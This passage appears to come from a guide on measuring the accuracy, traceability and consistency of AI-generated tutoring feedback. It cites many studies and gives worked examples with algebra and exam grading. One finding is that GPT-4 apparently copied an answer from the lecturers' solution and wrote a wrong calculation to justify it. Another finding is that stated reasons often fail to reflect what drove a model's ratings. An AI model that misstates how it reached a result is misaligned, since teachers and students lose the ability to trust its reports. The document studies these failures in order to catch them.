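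The program may still fetch the wrong passage. For 3(2x + 4), it could return a page on factorising, which uses the same symbols for the reverse operation. The model can also misuse the right passage. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) warns that an answer can include a valid link to a textbook and still misinterpret it, and cites evidence that models often make poor use of information in the middle of a long prompt. According to *Potential for Enhanced Learning in Machine Learning Classes* (2026), reviews consistently find that the benefit of supplying passages depends on the task, the relevance of the passages and the method of evaluation.

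A **calculator or code runner** does the arithmetic outside the model. The model or the surrounding program writes an expression, other software computes it, and the result goes back into the prompt. For equations, the software can solve each of the student's lines separately:

| Line | Solution |
|---|---|
| 3(2x + 4) − 2 = 16 | x = 1 |
| 6x + 4 − 2 = 16 | x = 7/3 |
| 6x + 2 = 16 | x = 7/3 |
| 6x = 14 | x = 7/3 |

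The solution changes at the second line, so the mistake happened there, and no language model had to judge it. But the software can't explain why the student made the mistake, and it works only if the program has copied the handwriting or typing correctly.

A calculator can't tell whether the model has set up the right calculation. In one Munich message about holiday spending, GPT-4 wrote 259.02195 + 0.27891 · 2700 − 66.71902 · 2 = 945.3599. The sum is actually 878.64, and a calculator would have caught the error. However, 945.36 is the right prediction, because "has children" should be entered as 1, not 2. GPT-4 had probably copied the result from the lecturers' solution and built a wrong calculation around it. Software that corrected the total would have replaced the right prediction with a wrong one. If a check fails, the program should hold back the whole message or have the model rewrite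 it.

### Five kinds of error to count

The scheme below separates five kinds of error, because a single error rate doesn't show which material is missing. The examples are for a student who wrote 6x + 4 − 2 = 16 and got x = 7/3.

| Error | What the feedback does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong fact | States something false about the subject or the task | "A number in front of brackets multiplies only the x term." |
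| Misread answer | Attributes something to the student that isn't in the work | "You got x = 3/7." |
| Missed mistake | Accepts a wrong step or answer | "Your first line is right." |
| Invented mistake | Rejects a correct step or answer | "6x = 14 doesn't follow from 6x + 2 = 16." |
| Wrong diagnosis | Finds the mistake but gives the wrong cause | "You multiplied both terms, but worked out 3 × 4 as 4." |

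The last example is wrong for this student because the record shows the same omission on two earlier exercises. Without that record, the cause would be less certain, and it would be better to ask the student than to offer a diagnosis. *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (2026) similarly recommends that a system not sound authoritative when it has no reason to be sure.

Existing schemes make some of these distinctions. *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) distinguishes between invented details about the student's solution, invented details about the task, and incorrect feedback. *The Missing Evaluation Axis* gives one score for whether a tutor notices a mistake and another for whether it points to the right place.

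The person doing the counting should list the student's mistakes before reading the feedback, because it's easy to overlook a mistake that a confident comment leaves out. These rules keep the counts comparable:

- If one error causes another, count the first and make a note of the second. A model that misreads 4 as 9 and then objects to the 9 has misread the answer.
- Leaving out a small slip to concentrate on the main problem is good teaching. Count a missed mistake only if the feedback calls wrong work right or leaves out the most important problem.
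- Report missed mistakes as a share of the feedback on wrong work, and invented mistakes as a share of the feedback on work with at least one correct step. Otherwise, a class with mostly right answers will make the model look good at finding mistakes.
- Sample every type of task. Even if 100 messages contain no errors, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, and 100 messages about one task say little about the others.

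The remedy depends on the kind of error. When the feedback in Munich rejected euro amounts, it reported mistakes that learners had not made, which calls for a better marking guide. The false explanations of ordinal data were factual errors, and these call for a textbook passage. A separate check is needed to see whether the reasons in a message fit its verdict.

### What the retrieval-based tutors measured

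Several tutors combine retrieval with information about the learner's level, which is close to a full personalised prompt. Few tests of these tutors could have detected all five errors.

*LPITutor* (Liu, 2025) measures the factual accuracy of a system that adds retrieved course passages and details about the learner to a language model's prompt. These details include prior knowledge, earlier questions and preferred style of explanation. Experts checked the system's answers to computer science questions against the lecture materials. The average accuracy score was 0.72 for the language model alone, 0.88 with retrieval and 0.94 for the full system. In a separate test, accuracy fell from 97% on beginner questions to 89% on advanced ones.

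The gain from retrieval is large, but the full system changed the prompt design and added learner details at the same time, so the last six points can't be credited to personalisation. Liu also names GPT-3.5 as the system's model but describes testing GPT-4. Most importantly, LPITutor answered questions rather than commenting on a student's work, so it had no student answer to misread and no mistakes to miss or invent. The same limit applies to the 88% accuracy that *Reducing Barriers to Academic Support* (2026) cites for a chatbot on a database course.

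Balavar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing tutoring systems by leveraging tailored promptings and domain knowledge*, sorted 30 simulated students into three skill levels and generated programming feedback for each level on three tasks. They measured readability, response time and the number of sentences, but did not check whether the feedback was true. Feedback for below-average students was easier to read than general feedback. Their system generates five replies and keeps the most common answer. This can remove occasional errors, but a mistake as frequent as the wrong table in Munich, which appeared in about half the messages, could easily be in the answer the system keeps.

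MerryQuery combines retrieval with a learning profile and checks its replies against external sources. Tabarsi (2025), in *Developing LLM-Powered Trustworthy Agents for Personalized Learning Support*, reports better reliability and student understanding in early results, but the abstract gives no figures. Tabarsi, Basarkar and colleagues (2025), in *MerryQuery*, add that it cites its sources and lets instructors monitor conversations. Both features make errors easier to find but don't measure how many there are.

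Some scores can be mistaken for measures of accuracy. *Learning Engagement Assistant (LEA)* (2026) had no human-written reference answers, so it used the system's own answer as the reference for two of its four scores. It correctly treats those two scores as measures of internal consistency. A tutor that faithfully repeats an irrelevant passage could do well on them. Student satisfaction is no better a substitute for accuracy, since *BLADE* (2026) cites evidence that students' preferences can conflict with fidelity to the course materials.

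Retrieval may also do little for personalisation. In *PersonaPath* (2026), a small model planned sequences of topics for learners. Retrieval raised the share of plans with a valid structure from 39.7% to 73.8%, but the share that suited the learner rose only from 12.5% to 19.3%. Asking the model to reason step by step, without retrieval, raised the share that suited the learner to 43.9%. Course texts provide information about the subject, but the model still has to work out how it applies to a particular student.

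### Error rates with newer models

The 7% figure from Munich is for a model that is now more than three years old. In a follow-up, Ippisch and colleagues tested the newer GPT-4o on 179 student answers from the next year's mock exam, but they didn't update the figure because they counted kinds of feedback rather than errors. With the platform's original prompt, GPT-4o never advised students on checking their own work, partly because a length limit cut some replies short. When prompted for each kind of feedback, it included such advice in 78% of replies. No prompt produced explanations of the underlying concept in more than about 25% of replies, and the researchers suspect that the model needed course materials to identify what would help.

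In AlGhamdi's study, Claude Opus 4.6 graded handwritten exams in a mix of Arabic and English. AlGhamdi, who teaches the course, checked 400 of its comments and found errors in 20 (5.0%). Only 20 of the 400 comments were about drawings, but 12 of those had errors. The error rate for the rest was 2.1%. As in Munich, errors were more common where students had lost marks (7.2%) than where they had full marks (2.2%).

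Other errors came from misreading the page. In one case, a student had crossed out the right option and circled a wrong one, and Claude credited the crossed-out answer. In another, Claude gave full marks despite a mistake in a drawing, apparently because of a note the student had written beside it. Supplying a solution or textbook passage would not prevent these errors.

The 5% figure may be slightly too low. AlGhamdi was the only judge, and Claude's marks were on average 0.68 points out of 20 too high, which suggests that it overlooked some weaknesses. On the analysis questions, AlGhamdi and Claude gave different marks to 45 of 120 answers, but AlGhamdi found fault with only one comment, so a comment can evidently count as accurate even when the mark beside it is too generous.

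Newer models probably make fewer errors, but comparing the 7.0% in Munich with AlGhamdi's 5.0% can't show how many fewer, because the subjects, students and definitions of an error all differ. The Munich researchers counted even single confusing words as errors. A fair comparison would require sending the Munich answers to a current model and applying the same definition.

### How many errors each student meets

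An error rate per message makes the problem look smaller than it is for a student, who receives many messages. In Munich, each student got about 34 (2,389 / 70). At 7%, that makes 34 × 0.07 ≈ 2.4 errors per student. If the errors are independent, the chance of meeting at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.07)³⁴ = 1 − 0.93³⁴ ≈ 0.92.

One reason to doubt that the errors were independent is that they clustered in certain tasks. Almost every student answered the two worst tasks, each with an error rate above 40%, and allowing for those two raises the result slightly, to about 93%.

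Errors may also cluster in certain students. Feedback on wrong answers is riskier, so students with many wrong answers are more exposed, and an error in one task can carry over into the next. GPT-4 sometimes ignored an intermediate value that the exam provided for students who had failed the previous task. At the Munich rates, a student with 8 wrong answers out of 34 would receive 1.6 errors on average and have an 80% chance of receiving at least one. A student with 26 wrong answers would receive 3.1 on average and have a 96% chance of at least one. In a class split equally between these two types of student, 88% would receive at least one error. The weaker students are probably less able to recognise the errors.

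The same formula shows what lower error rates would achieve over 34 messages:

| Messages with errors | Average errors per student | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 2.4 | 92% |
| 5% | 1.7 | 83% |
| 2% | 0.7 | 50% |
| 1% | 0.3 | 29% |

A student who gets ten messages a week receives 34 messages in less than a month. Over 340 messages, even a 1% error rate gives a 97% chance of at least one error.

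## Checking that explanations are supported

Feedback can give the right verdict for a reason that nothing supports. Such reasons take four main forms.

| Problem | Example for the student who wrote 6x + 4 − 2 = 16 | Why it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The reason contradicts the mark | "Incorrect. You expanded the brackets and solved every line correctly." | If the reason were true, the answer would be right |
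| The student never wrote the quotation or step | "Your line 6x + 12 = 16 leaves out the −2." | The work contains no such line |
| The learner record contains no such information | "You usually rush." | The record has no entries about speed |
| The answer can't reveal the cause | "You believe the 3 belongs only to the 2x." | A student who knows the rule but overlooks the 4 writes the same line |

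*Dean of LLM Tutors* (2025) distinguishes between feedback that conflicts with the student's work or the assignment, feedback that contradicts itself, and feedback that conflicts with facts about the subject. These categories cover contradictory reasons and invented lines. The comment "You usually rush" doesn't conflict with the work, the assignment, the rest of the feedback or the subject, so someone who checks only for contradictions will miss it.

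### Checking a message claim by claim

The checker needs the message and the exact prompt behind it, because the learner record may have changed since. The check has four steps:

1. Split the message into claims that can each be true or false. Questions and advice don't count unless they assume something, as "Why did you rush?" does.
2. Assign each claim to the place where its evidence should be: the student's work, the learner record or the subject material.
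3. Look there and mark the claim as supported, contradicted or untraceable. It is untraceable if the sources neither confirm nor rule it out.
4. Read the reasons together and ask whether they would justify the verdict if they were all true.

Suppose the model writes: "x = 7/3 isn't the solution. In your first line, you multiplied 2x by 3 but left the 4 as it was. A number in front of brackets multiplies every term inside them. You missed the second term in two earlier exercises as well. You usually rush. You also made a mistake when you divided 14 by 6."

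| Claim | Where to look | Result |
|---|---|---|
| x = 7/3 isn't the solution | Subject material: the correct solution is x = 1 | Supported |
| The student left the 4 as it was | Work: the first line has 6x + 4 | Supported |
| The number multiplies every term | Subject material: the solution has 6x + 12 | Supported |
| The same error occurred in two earlier exercises | Record: both exercises are listed | Supported |
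| The student usually rushes | Record: no entry about speed | Untraceable |
| The student divided 14 by 6 incorrectly | Work: 14/6 is 7/3 | Contradicted |

The supported share is 4/6, or about 67%. This number is easy to inflate. If the model added "You wrote four lines" and "Your second line is 6x + 2 = 16", the share would rise to 6/8, or 75%, even though the message would still contain the same two unsupported claims. A report on a system should therefore also give the percentage of messages with at least one contradicted claim and the percentage with at least one untraceable claim. The contradicted claim does more harm in this example because it sends the student to look for a mistake in a correct line.

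### Whether the feedback fits the score

In *Automatic Essay Scoring and Feedback Generation in Basque Language Learning* (December 2025), Azurmendi, Arregi and Lopez de Lacalle automated something close to the fourth step. They used 3,200 essays from an advanced Basque exam, with grades and comments from professional evaluators. They fine-tuned Latxa, an open Basque language model, to grade the correctness of the language, write a short comment and quote examples of errors. They compared the fine-tuned model with the original Latxa, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The task involved no learner profile.

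To measure consistency, a separate classifier read only the comment and guessed the grade. Azurmendi and colleagues then calculated the agreement between the guesses and the grades as a quadratic weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ), with wᵢⱼ = (i − j)²

Here Oᵢⱼ is the number of essays with guessed grade i and actual grade j, and Eᵢⱼ is the number expected by chance. A guess two grades off counts four times as much as a guess one grade off. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0, and the study multiplies the results by 100.

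The "actual" grade in this calculation must be the one the model gave. Otherwise the fine-tuned Latxa could hardly have scored 96.8, since its grades scored only 57.2 for agreement with the evaluators'.

| Model | Comment fits the model's own grade | Grade agrees with the evaluators | Quoted sentences that contain an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latxa 70B, fine-tuned | 96.8 | 57.2 | 66% |
| Latxa 70B, unmodified | 86.2 | 21.4 | 61% |
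| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78.5 | 18.9 | 73% |
| GPT-5 | 44.1 | 17.6 | 82% |

Smaller fine-tuned versions of Latxa scored between 94.1 and 97.3 for consistency. The grade the classifier predicted from GPT-5's comments often differed from the grade GPT-5 gave. But the classifier was presumably trained on the evaluators' brief comments, which fine-tuned Latxa had learned to imitate. GPT-5's score may therefore be low partly because its comments were written in a style unfamiliar to the classifier.

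The measure also doesn't depend on the essay. If a model gives a flawless essay a D and comments that it is full of mistakes, the comment fits the grade perfectly. The unmodified Latxa's comments mostly fitted its grades, even though most of those grades didn't fit the essays. Azurmendi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't assess the quality of the comments or compare them with the evaluators' comments. They also didn't measure how many of a student's errors each model missed.

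GPT-5 had the lowest consistency but gave the best evidence. Every sentence it quoted was in the essay, compared with 98% for the fine-tuned Latxa, and its quotations were the most likely to contain a real error. Many of its examples were spelling and vocabulary errors, some of which the scanning software may have introduced when converting the handwriting to text. So a quotation can match the stored text even though the student never wrote it.

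The human checkers agreed on whether a quoted sentence was in the essay for 96% of the examples, but agreed on whether it contained an error for only 71%. Two people should independently check at least a sample of the claims that need judgement.

### Whether requiring quotations helps

Asking a weak model to quote the student's work can produce more invented evidence instead of preventing it. In *A Risk-Adaptive and Evidence-Constrained Framework for Generative AI Feedback in Programming Education* (Wang, 2026), a very small model with 1.5 billion parameters wrote 544 messages about students' failed programs. The model could include an excerpt from the code but had to copy it exactly. Only 16 messages contained an exact match. In another 484, software removed references it couldn't verify. Adding the student's recent attempts to the prompt didn't help, with four or five exact matches per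 136 messages either way.

After a round of repairs, 95% of these messages had all the required parts, such as an observation and a next step. A message can therefore look complete even when its evidence is missing. Removing a false quotation also leaves in place the claim it was supposed to support, so that claim needs checking again.

The Basque results show that larger models quote much better. *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading* (2026) even suggests that hallucination may no longer be a serious problem in such grading tasks, because a spot-check of feedback from Grok found no factual errors. That is encouraging for facts and quotations, but a check for factual errors can easily miss when an explanation of a student's mistake is only a plausible guess.

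A quotation may be real but not support the claim beside it. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) examined medical claims with at least one quotation that software found word for word in the source. By a strict standard, the quotations supported 36% of the claims from gpt-4.1-mini, 79% from gpt-5-mini and 62% from gpt-5.4-mini. By a lenient standard, the figures were 87% to almost 100%, so most quotations were relevant but many claims went further than their evidence. For gpt-5.4-mini, strict support was 77% for claims under 25 words and 52% for claims of 35 words or more. Shorter claims leave less room to add something the quotation doesn't cover.

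*Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) found that forcing a model to cite passages, or adding the citations afterwards, helped to identify evidence, but the citations then matched the meaning of their claims less well.

None of these studies compared feedback on the same student work with and without required quotations, so the size of any benefit is unknown. Requiring quotations is still worthwhile because a program can easily catch invented ones by searching the student's work for the quoted text. A person can then judge whether the quotation supports the claim. Claims about the learner should also cite a dated entry in the record, and the program should drop any claim that has no source.

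The search must allow for differences in formatting. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026) checked 5.4 million quotations in a database about plants and animals and found 90% of them word for word in the source. Some of the failures came from the way the database stored quotation marks. For equations, the program should ignore spaces and treat different minus signs as the same character. It must never treat 6x + 4 and 6x + 12 as a match.

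### Causes that the answer can't reveal

Quotations are least useful for checking claims about what caused an error. The quotation "You wrote 6x + 4" is accurate, but even together with the two earlier errors it doesn't prove that the student holds a false belief about brackets.

Current models tend to diagnose too much. Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Validity*, gave GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5 transcripts of 100 moments in online mathematics lessons where a student was struggling. For each moment, the models had to choose one of five causes, including a conceptual gap and a slip in carrying out a correct method, or withhold a diagnosis. Two researchers labelled the same moments and discussed their disagreements until they agreed on one label for each.

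The researchers withheld a diagnosis in 21 cases, and each model did so in only 9 or 10. In one case, the recording broke off while the student was still working through a division, yet all three models diagnosed a conceptual gap. Wrongly diagnosing a conceptual gap was also their most common mistake for every other kind of difficulty, including slips, though the sample contained only six of these.

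The models agreed with each other more than with the researchers. Cohen's kappa, which counts all disagreements equally, was 0.76 to 0.78 between models and 0.52 to 0.60 between each model and the researchers' agreed labels. A majority vote of the three models did no better than the best single model. If a second model confirms that a student has a conceptual gap, the two models may agree because they share a bias.

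The labels aren't certain either, since the two researchers disagreed on 29 cases before their discussion. They also deliberately included many difficult cases, and the transcripts left out the students' written work. But the models rarely withheld a diagnosis, even though missing evidence is a reason to do so. One experienced tutor told Cohn and colleagues that students who repeatedly get the wrong correction for a slip may start to believe they are bad at mathematics.

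Detecting an error and explaining it also seem to be different abilities. *MisconceptDialogue* (Lee, Woo and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The model that was best at detecting mistakes in a mix of right and wrong answers was the worst at naming the misconception. The model that was best at naming misconceptions chose the correct one from 55 options 54.5% of the time.

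Even a student's later success doesn't confirm that the tutor diagnosed the misconception correctly. When Lee and colleagues gave tutors a deliberately wrong misconception, simulated students solved a follow-up problem 80.8% of the time, compared with 76.6% when the tutors were given the correct one. The difference could be due to chance. The tutors may have ignored the diagnosis, or the simulated students may have recovered with any reasonable help. The result therefore doesn't show that diagnosis is useless for real students.

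A prompt can at least make the model check for other explanations. *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (2026) gives an essay-scoring prompt that requires the evidence first, then the score that the marking rules assign to it, then the rationale. Before choosing a score, the model must check whether something other than writing skill could explain the evidence. For feedback, the instruction could be: "Before naming a cause, check whether another cause would produce the same line. If so, describe the line and ask a question."

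### Whether stated reasons are the model's real reasons

A reason can be true, relevant and traceable without having influenced the model's decision. In the Basque study, an 8-billion-parameter version of Latxa graded best when it wrote the grade first, then the comment and the examples. Its agreement with the evaluators was 39.5 in that order, and 16.7 when it wrote the examples and the comment before the grade. A language model writes from beginning to end, so a comment written after the grade can't have influenced it, yet these comments still scored 94.3 for consistency. The model may have responded to the same errors internally before it wrote the grade, but the comment alone can't prove that.

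A more direct test is to remove the evidence a model cites and see whether its rating changes. *From Scoring to Explanations* (Bueno, Bühler and colleagues, 2026) had nine open language models rate the quality of teachers' feedback in lesson transcripts on a scale from 1 to 7. Each model also listed ten sentences as the biggest influences on its rating. The researchers deleted those sentences one at a time and had the same model rate the transcript again. After ten deletions, the average rating had fallen by about 0.4 points for the largest model and by 0.2 or less for the others. Deleting random sentences changed the ratings even less in the three models tested this way.

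Bueno and colleagues concluded that such reasons are unreliable as faithful justifications. But their figures may understate how much the models relied on the listed sentences. Deleting an example of good feedback should lower the rating and deleting a bad one should raise it, so the two effects partly cancel out in the average. A long transcript may also contain the same evidence in other sentences. The models were also poor raters, since none was more accurate than giving every transcript the same middling score.

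Models vary widely in how much they depend on their written reasoning. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested 16 models by removing single steps from their reasoning. Most general-purpose models usually still reached the same answer. For o4-mini, a model trained to reason at length, 74% to 88% of the steps were necessary on five of six tasks. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, 54% were necessary on school mathematics problems. A model's explanation therefore doesn't necessarily describe how it reached its answer, though the answer sometimes does depend on the written reasoning.

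### Why a traceable reason is still useful

A teacher can check "You left the 4 unchanged" against the student's first line without knowing how the model found the error. A teacher can also use evidence to reject a traceable reason, for example by showing that the quoted line belongs to another student.

Even if a teacher can trace the model's reason, they can't tell from it what the model will do with the next student's work. The model may have compared the first line with the correct solution, or it may have repeated the misconception listed in the prompt. To find out, a tester can keep the prompt the same but replace the student's work with a solution that expands the brackets correctly and goes wrong later. If the model still reports a bracket error, its earlier explanation was right partly because the student happened to make the error listed in the prompt.

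In *Designing Gaze Analytics for ELA Instruction* (2025), a small study with seven teachers, AI-written reports on students' reading raised concerns about factual reliability, especially where teachers couldn't compare the findings with the raw data. A feedback system can avoid this problem by showing the source next to each claim. For the student with the equation, it would highlight 6x + 4 in the first line and show the dates of the two earlier errors. Students need only the short message, but Wang recommends giving instructors the fuller record, including how uncertain the system was. The system would have no source to show for "You usually rush", so it should delete that sentence before the teacher reads it.

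## Measuring whether the same work gets the same feedback

Even if a message is accurate and has a source for every claim, the student might have received different advice had the program sent the same prompt a minute later. To detect this variation, a tester has to generate several messages for the same work.

### What to hold fixed and what to compare

The tester keeps the whole prompt fixed, including the learner profile, along with the model version and its settings. If the system retrieves textbook passages, the tester saves them and sends the same ones each time. The program must not update the learner record between runs, or the test will also measure changes across sessions.

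The wording of the messages may vary. The verdict, the error identified and the next step advised should not. Here are five invented messages to the student who wrote 6x + 4 − 2 = 16 and got x = 7/3:

| Message | Verdict | Error identified | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Not quite. What does the 3 do to each term in the brackets?" | Wrong | Brackets | Rework the first line |
| "7/3 isn't right. You multiplied 2x by 3 but not the 4. Try that line again." | Wrong | Brackets | Rework the first line |
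| "There's a mistake in your first line. Multiply each term in the brackets by 3." | Wrong | Brackets | Rework the first line |
| "Not quite. Put 7/3 back into the equation. Do the two sides agree?" | Wrong | None named | Check the answer |
| "Nearly. Look again at your last division." | Wrong | Division | Redo the division |

All five messages give the same verdict, but only three agree on the error and the next step. The fourth gives sound advice but leaves the student more to work out, and the fifth is false. A consistency test counts both as differences, so an accuracy check is needed to distinguish the sound message from the false one.

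Yes-or-no scores like those in *The Missing Evaluation Axis* aren't enough to show that two messages give the same feedback, because both can name a genuine mistake and still send the student to different lines. The tester has to record which mistake and which step each message identifies.

### Running the test

1. Choose about 40 answers across the range of quality. Include correct answers, correct answers by an unusual method, answers with one clear error, answers with several errors, and answers that are partly right. A random sample from a class may contain too many easy cases.
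2. Generate five messages for each answer, each in a fresh session with any memory feature turned off. Spread the runs over several days, because the load on the server can affect the text.
3. Shuffle the 200 messages and ask a teacher to code the three elements for each one, with the student's work alongside. "No error named" needs its own code.
4. Ask a second teacher to code a sample. If the coding is unreliable, the feedback will look less consistent than it is.
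5. For each element, report the share of answers on which all five messages agree, and the share on which all five agree and are right. List every answer on which they differ.

The three elements are better kept separate than combined into one score. *Into the Unknown* (2026), which tests automated grading of AI-written research, uses a similar design. Two models each grade 52 submissions four times, and the researchers measure agreement separately for the overall grade, the pass decisions and each rating in the marking guide.

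A test of this size gives only a rough figure. If all five messages agree on 31 of the 40 answers (78%), the true share could be from about 62% to 88%. Five matching messages also don't prove that an answer is stable. If one message in ten goes wrong, all five will still be right 59% of the time.

### How 95% becomes 77%

Suppose each run gives the right verdict with probability 0.95, independently of the others. All five runs are then right with probability 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77, so about 23% of answers will get at least one wrong verdict in five runs. If the error it identifies and the next step it suggests are also each right 95% of the time, independently, the chance that all three elements are right in all five runs is 0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.46.

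Real errors usually cluster, and an average can't show where. These three invented systems give a verdict on 100 answers:

| System | Right verdicts on average | All five runs right | All five runs agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every answer has a 95% chance of the right verdict | 95% | 77% | 77% |
| 90 answers always get the right verdict, 10 get it half the time | 95% | 90% | 91% |
| 95 answers always get the right verdict, 5 never do | 95% | 95% | 100% |

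In the second system, the verdict on ten answers is a coin toss, but the 95% average doesn't show this. A tester can list these answers and look for what they have in common, such as a method missing from the marking guide. The third system gives each answer the same verdict every time, but for five students that verdict is wrong.

### 435 exam scripts marked four times

The published results on repeated runs cover marks rather than feedback text, and none of the studies describes including a learner profile in the prompt. *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (Schaus and Ronval, November 2026) reports on a mathematics entrance exam for engineering students in Belgium. For each question, Gemini 3.8 Flash received an image of the handwritten answer and a list of criteria. It decided whether the answer met each criterion and wrote feedback for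 the student, and ordinary software added up the points. The researchers ran the grading four times on 435 geometry scripts.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Intraclass correlation between runs | 0.99 |
| Average difference between two runs | 0.58 out of 40 points |
| Decisions on single criteria that were the same in all four runs | 97.1% |
| Scripts that passed in all four runs or failed in all four | 94.7% |
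| Scripts with the same total in all four runs | 49.0% |

The first and last rows describe the same marks. Each script had 28 criteria, so even rare changes affect many students. If the changes were independent, the chance of no change anywhere in a script would be 0.971²⁸ ≈ 0.44, which is close to the 49% that kept the same total.

The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in marks that comes from differences between scripts rather than between runs. The difference between two runs had a standard deviation of 1.14 points, so one run contributes a variance of about 1.14² / 2 ≈ 0.65. The marks had a standard deviation of about 8.5 points, or a variance of about 73. The correlation is therefore about (73 − 0.65) / 73 ≈ 0.99, which is high partly because the students' marks differed so much. In a class whose marks had a standard deviation of only 2 points, the same variation between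 runs would give a correlation of about (4 − 0.65) / 4 ≈ 0.84.

*Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (Zhao and Li, 2026) reports an even wider gap. A model identified only as GPT scored 996 short science answers three times. The intraclass correlation for the average of the three runs was 0.977, but two runs gave exactly the same score only 36% of the time. The scale had 21 possible scores, so many of the differences were small and may not matter much, but it does matter if feedback names a different error from one run to the next.

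The 23 scripts in Belgium that passed in some runs and failed in others averaged 19.88 points, just under the pass mark of 20. The least stable criteria were for a geometry proof, where the model had to judge whether a written argument was sufficient. A test set should therefore include borderline answers and open-ended arguments, even if most of the class's work is simpler.

### How much is known about the feedback itself

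Schaus and Ronval also tested whether the feedback fitted the individual student. For one trigonometry question, they gave Gemini 3.8 Flash each of 442 answers with five feedback messages, one written for that answer and four written for other students' answers. The model ranked the right message first in 89.6% of cases, compared with 20% for guessing. Most mix-ups involved almost identical solutions that were nearly complete.

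The feedback was therefore specific to the script, but the test doesn't measure consistency, because it used only one message per answer. Two messages could both fit a script with several errors and still advise the student to fix different ones. The test also doesn't measure accuracy, because the same model wrote the messages and matched them. If it misread a line of handwriting both times, the misreading could have helped it find the match.

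The Munich study compared the feedback given to different students with the same score, so it also didn't test repeated feedback on one answer. The closest evidence on repeated text comes from outside education. *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026) put the same 44 questions about a research paper to DeepSeek eight times. On a similarity scale where identical texts score 1, the answers averaged 0.66. Answers to the question about the paper's publication details scored 0.92, and answers to "what" questions were more alike than answers to "why" questions. Some of the differences may have been only in wording. But if feedback follows the same pattern, the verdict will be its most stable part, and a high consistency score for the verdict won't guarantee a stable explanation.

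### When every run makes the same mistake

If somebody entered x = 7/3 as the correct solution, all five messages would probably congratulate the student. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* repeated its marking experiment with DeepSeek-V3.2 at three temperatures. When given a false solution, the model marked about equally badly at all three, with an average error between 0.358 and 0.369 of the available marks.

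The same work can get different marks even when the AI has a correct marking guide. When AlGhamdi had Claude Opus 4.6 grade 15 handwritten exams twice, a week apart, the two runs differed by an average of 0.78 marks out of 20. The first run differed from AlGhamdi's own marks by an average of 1.45, and both runs were too generous. Agreement between the runs varied widely by question type. They gave the same mark to 96% of the multiple-choice answers, but to only 5 of the 15 drawings.

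Scoring the same work several times and taking the majority vote does little to bring AI scores closer to human ones. In Frohn's *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026), four models repeatedly scored 900 conversations in which high school students explained their mathematics to Khan Academy's AI assistant. Each model's agreement with itself across runs, measured by a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.89 to 0.97. Agreement with human raters was only about 0.70 to 0.77, and a majority vote of seven runs raised it by at most 0.02. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, concludes that repetition makes an estimate more precise but leaves it biased.

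### What fixing the temperature achieves

Setting the temperature to 0 usually makes results much more repeatable. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, sampling at a temperature of 0.7 caused between 38% and 100% of the variation between runs, depending on the model. AlGhamdi cites a study by Xue and colleagues in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet's agreement with itself was 0.985 at a temperature of 0 and 0.750 at a temperature of 1.

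Setting the temperature to zero does not guarantee identical marks. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, a small Gemini model at this setting repeated every mark on one exam but only 59.3% of the marks on another. The median spread between runs on the second exam was zero despite these changes. A school therefore can't assume that a setting that gave consistent marks on one assignment will do so on the next.

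Fixing the temperature doesn't make the marks more accurate. The models in the essay audit were about equally strict at both temperatures. In Frohn's study, GPT-5.4 Nano agreed more closely with the human raters at temperature 1 (0.75) than at zero (0.56), while GPT-5.4's agreement was about 0.70 at both.

The temperature setting isn't fully available on many current models. Frohn notes that GPT-5.4 accepts a temperature only when its reasoning is turned off, and that Google advises against changing it for Gemini 3 models. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, Claude 5 Sonnet ignores the setting, so changing it to zero has no effect.

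Models that don't allow low temperatures need more checking. In *Beyond Unit Tests*, Hajizada, Ansari and Di Caro (2026) graded the work of 23 machine learning students five times. With gpt-4.1 at a low temperature, 65.2% of students got the same total every time. With gpt-5, which required a temperature of at least 1, only 13.0% did, and one student's total varied by 5 points. The researchers attribute the gap to temperature, but the models also differ in other ways. With the smaller gpt-4.1-mini, only 47.8% of students got the same total every time.

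A low temperature can also make a system look more stable than it is. All five runs start from the same text and produce mostly the same words, so testers learn little about how the model would respond to a slightly different prompt. Another student might write the same wrong line with different spacing and get different advice. Testers should use the settings that students will encounter and, at low temperatures, vary the prompt as well as repeat it.

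### Rewording the prompt and changing the model

The tester can generate the 200 messages again with one of these changes at a time:

- The teaching instructions say the same thing in different words.
- The profile lists the same entries in a different order. (The profile swap test changes the entries themselves.)
- A new version of the model writes the messages.

To allow for chance variation, the tester can compare pairs of messages. For each answer, the five original messages form 10 pairs with each other and 25 mixed pairs with the five new messages. Suppose the next step matches in 80% of the original pairs. If it matches in 79% of the mixed pairs, the change had little effect. If it matches in only 55%, the change altered the advice, even if the new messages all agree with each other.

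The order of the entries in a learner's profile shouldn't affect the verdict or which error the tutor identifies. If it does, keeping one order in the template only partly solves the problem, because each new entry changes the list again. A shorter profile may work better.

When the model version changes, a change in feedback may be an improvement, so a teacher should read the messages for the answers on which the two versions disagree and decide which are better. *Validity Arguments For Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) suggests scoring the same set of responses in every scoring period, a practice known as trend-scoring in human marking. If the tester used new answers each term, a different result could come from the students instead of the model. Nobody should use this fixed set of answers to improve the prompt, and the same applies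 to the stored histories set aside for a final check.
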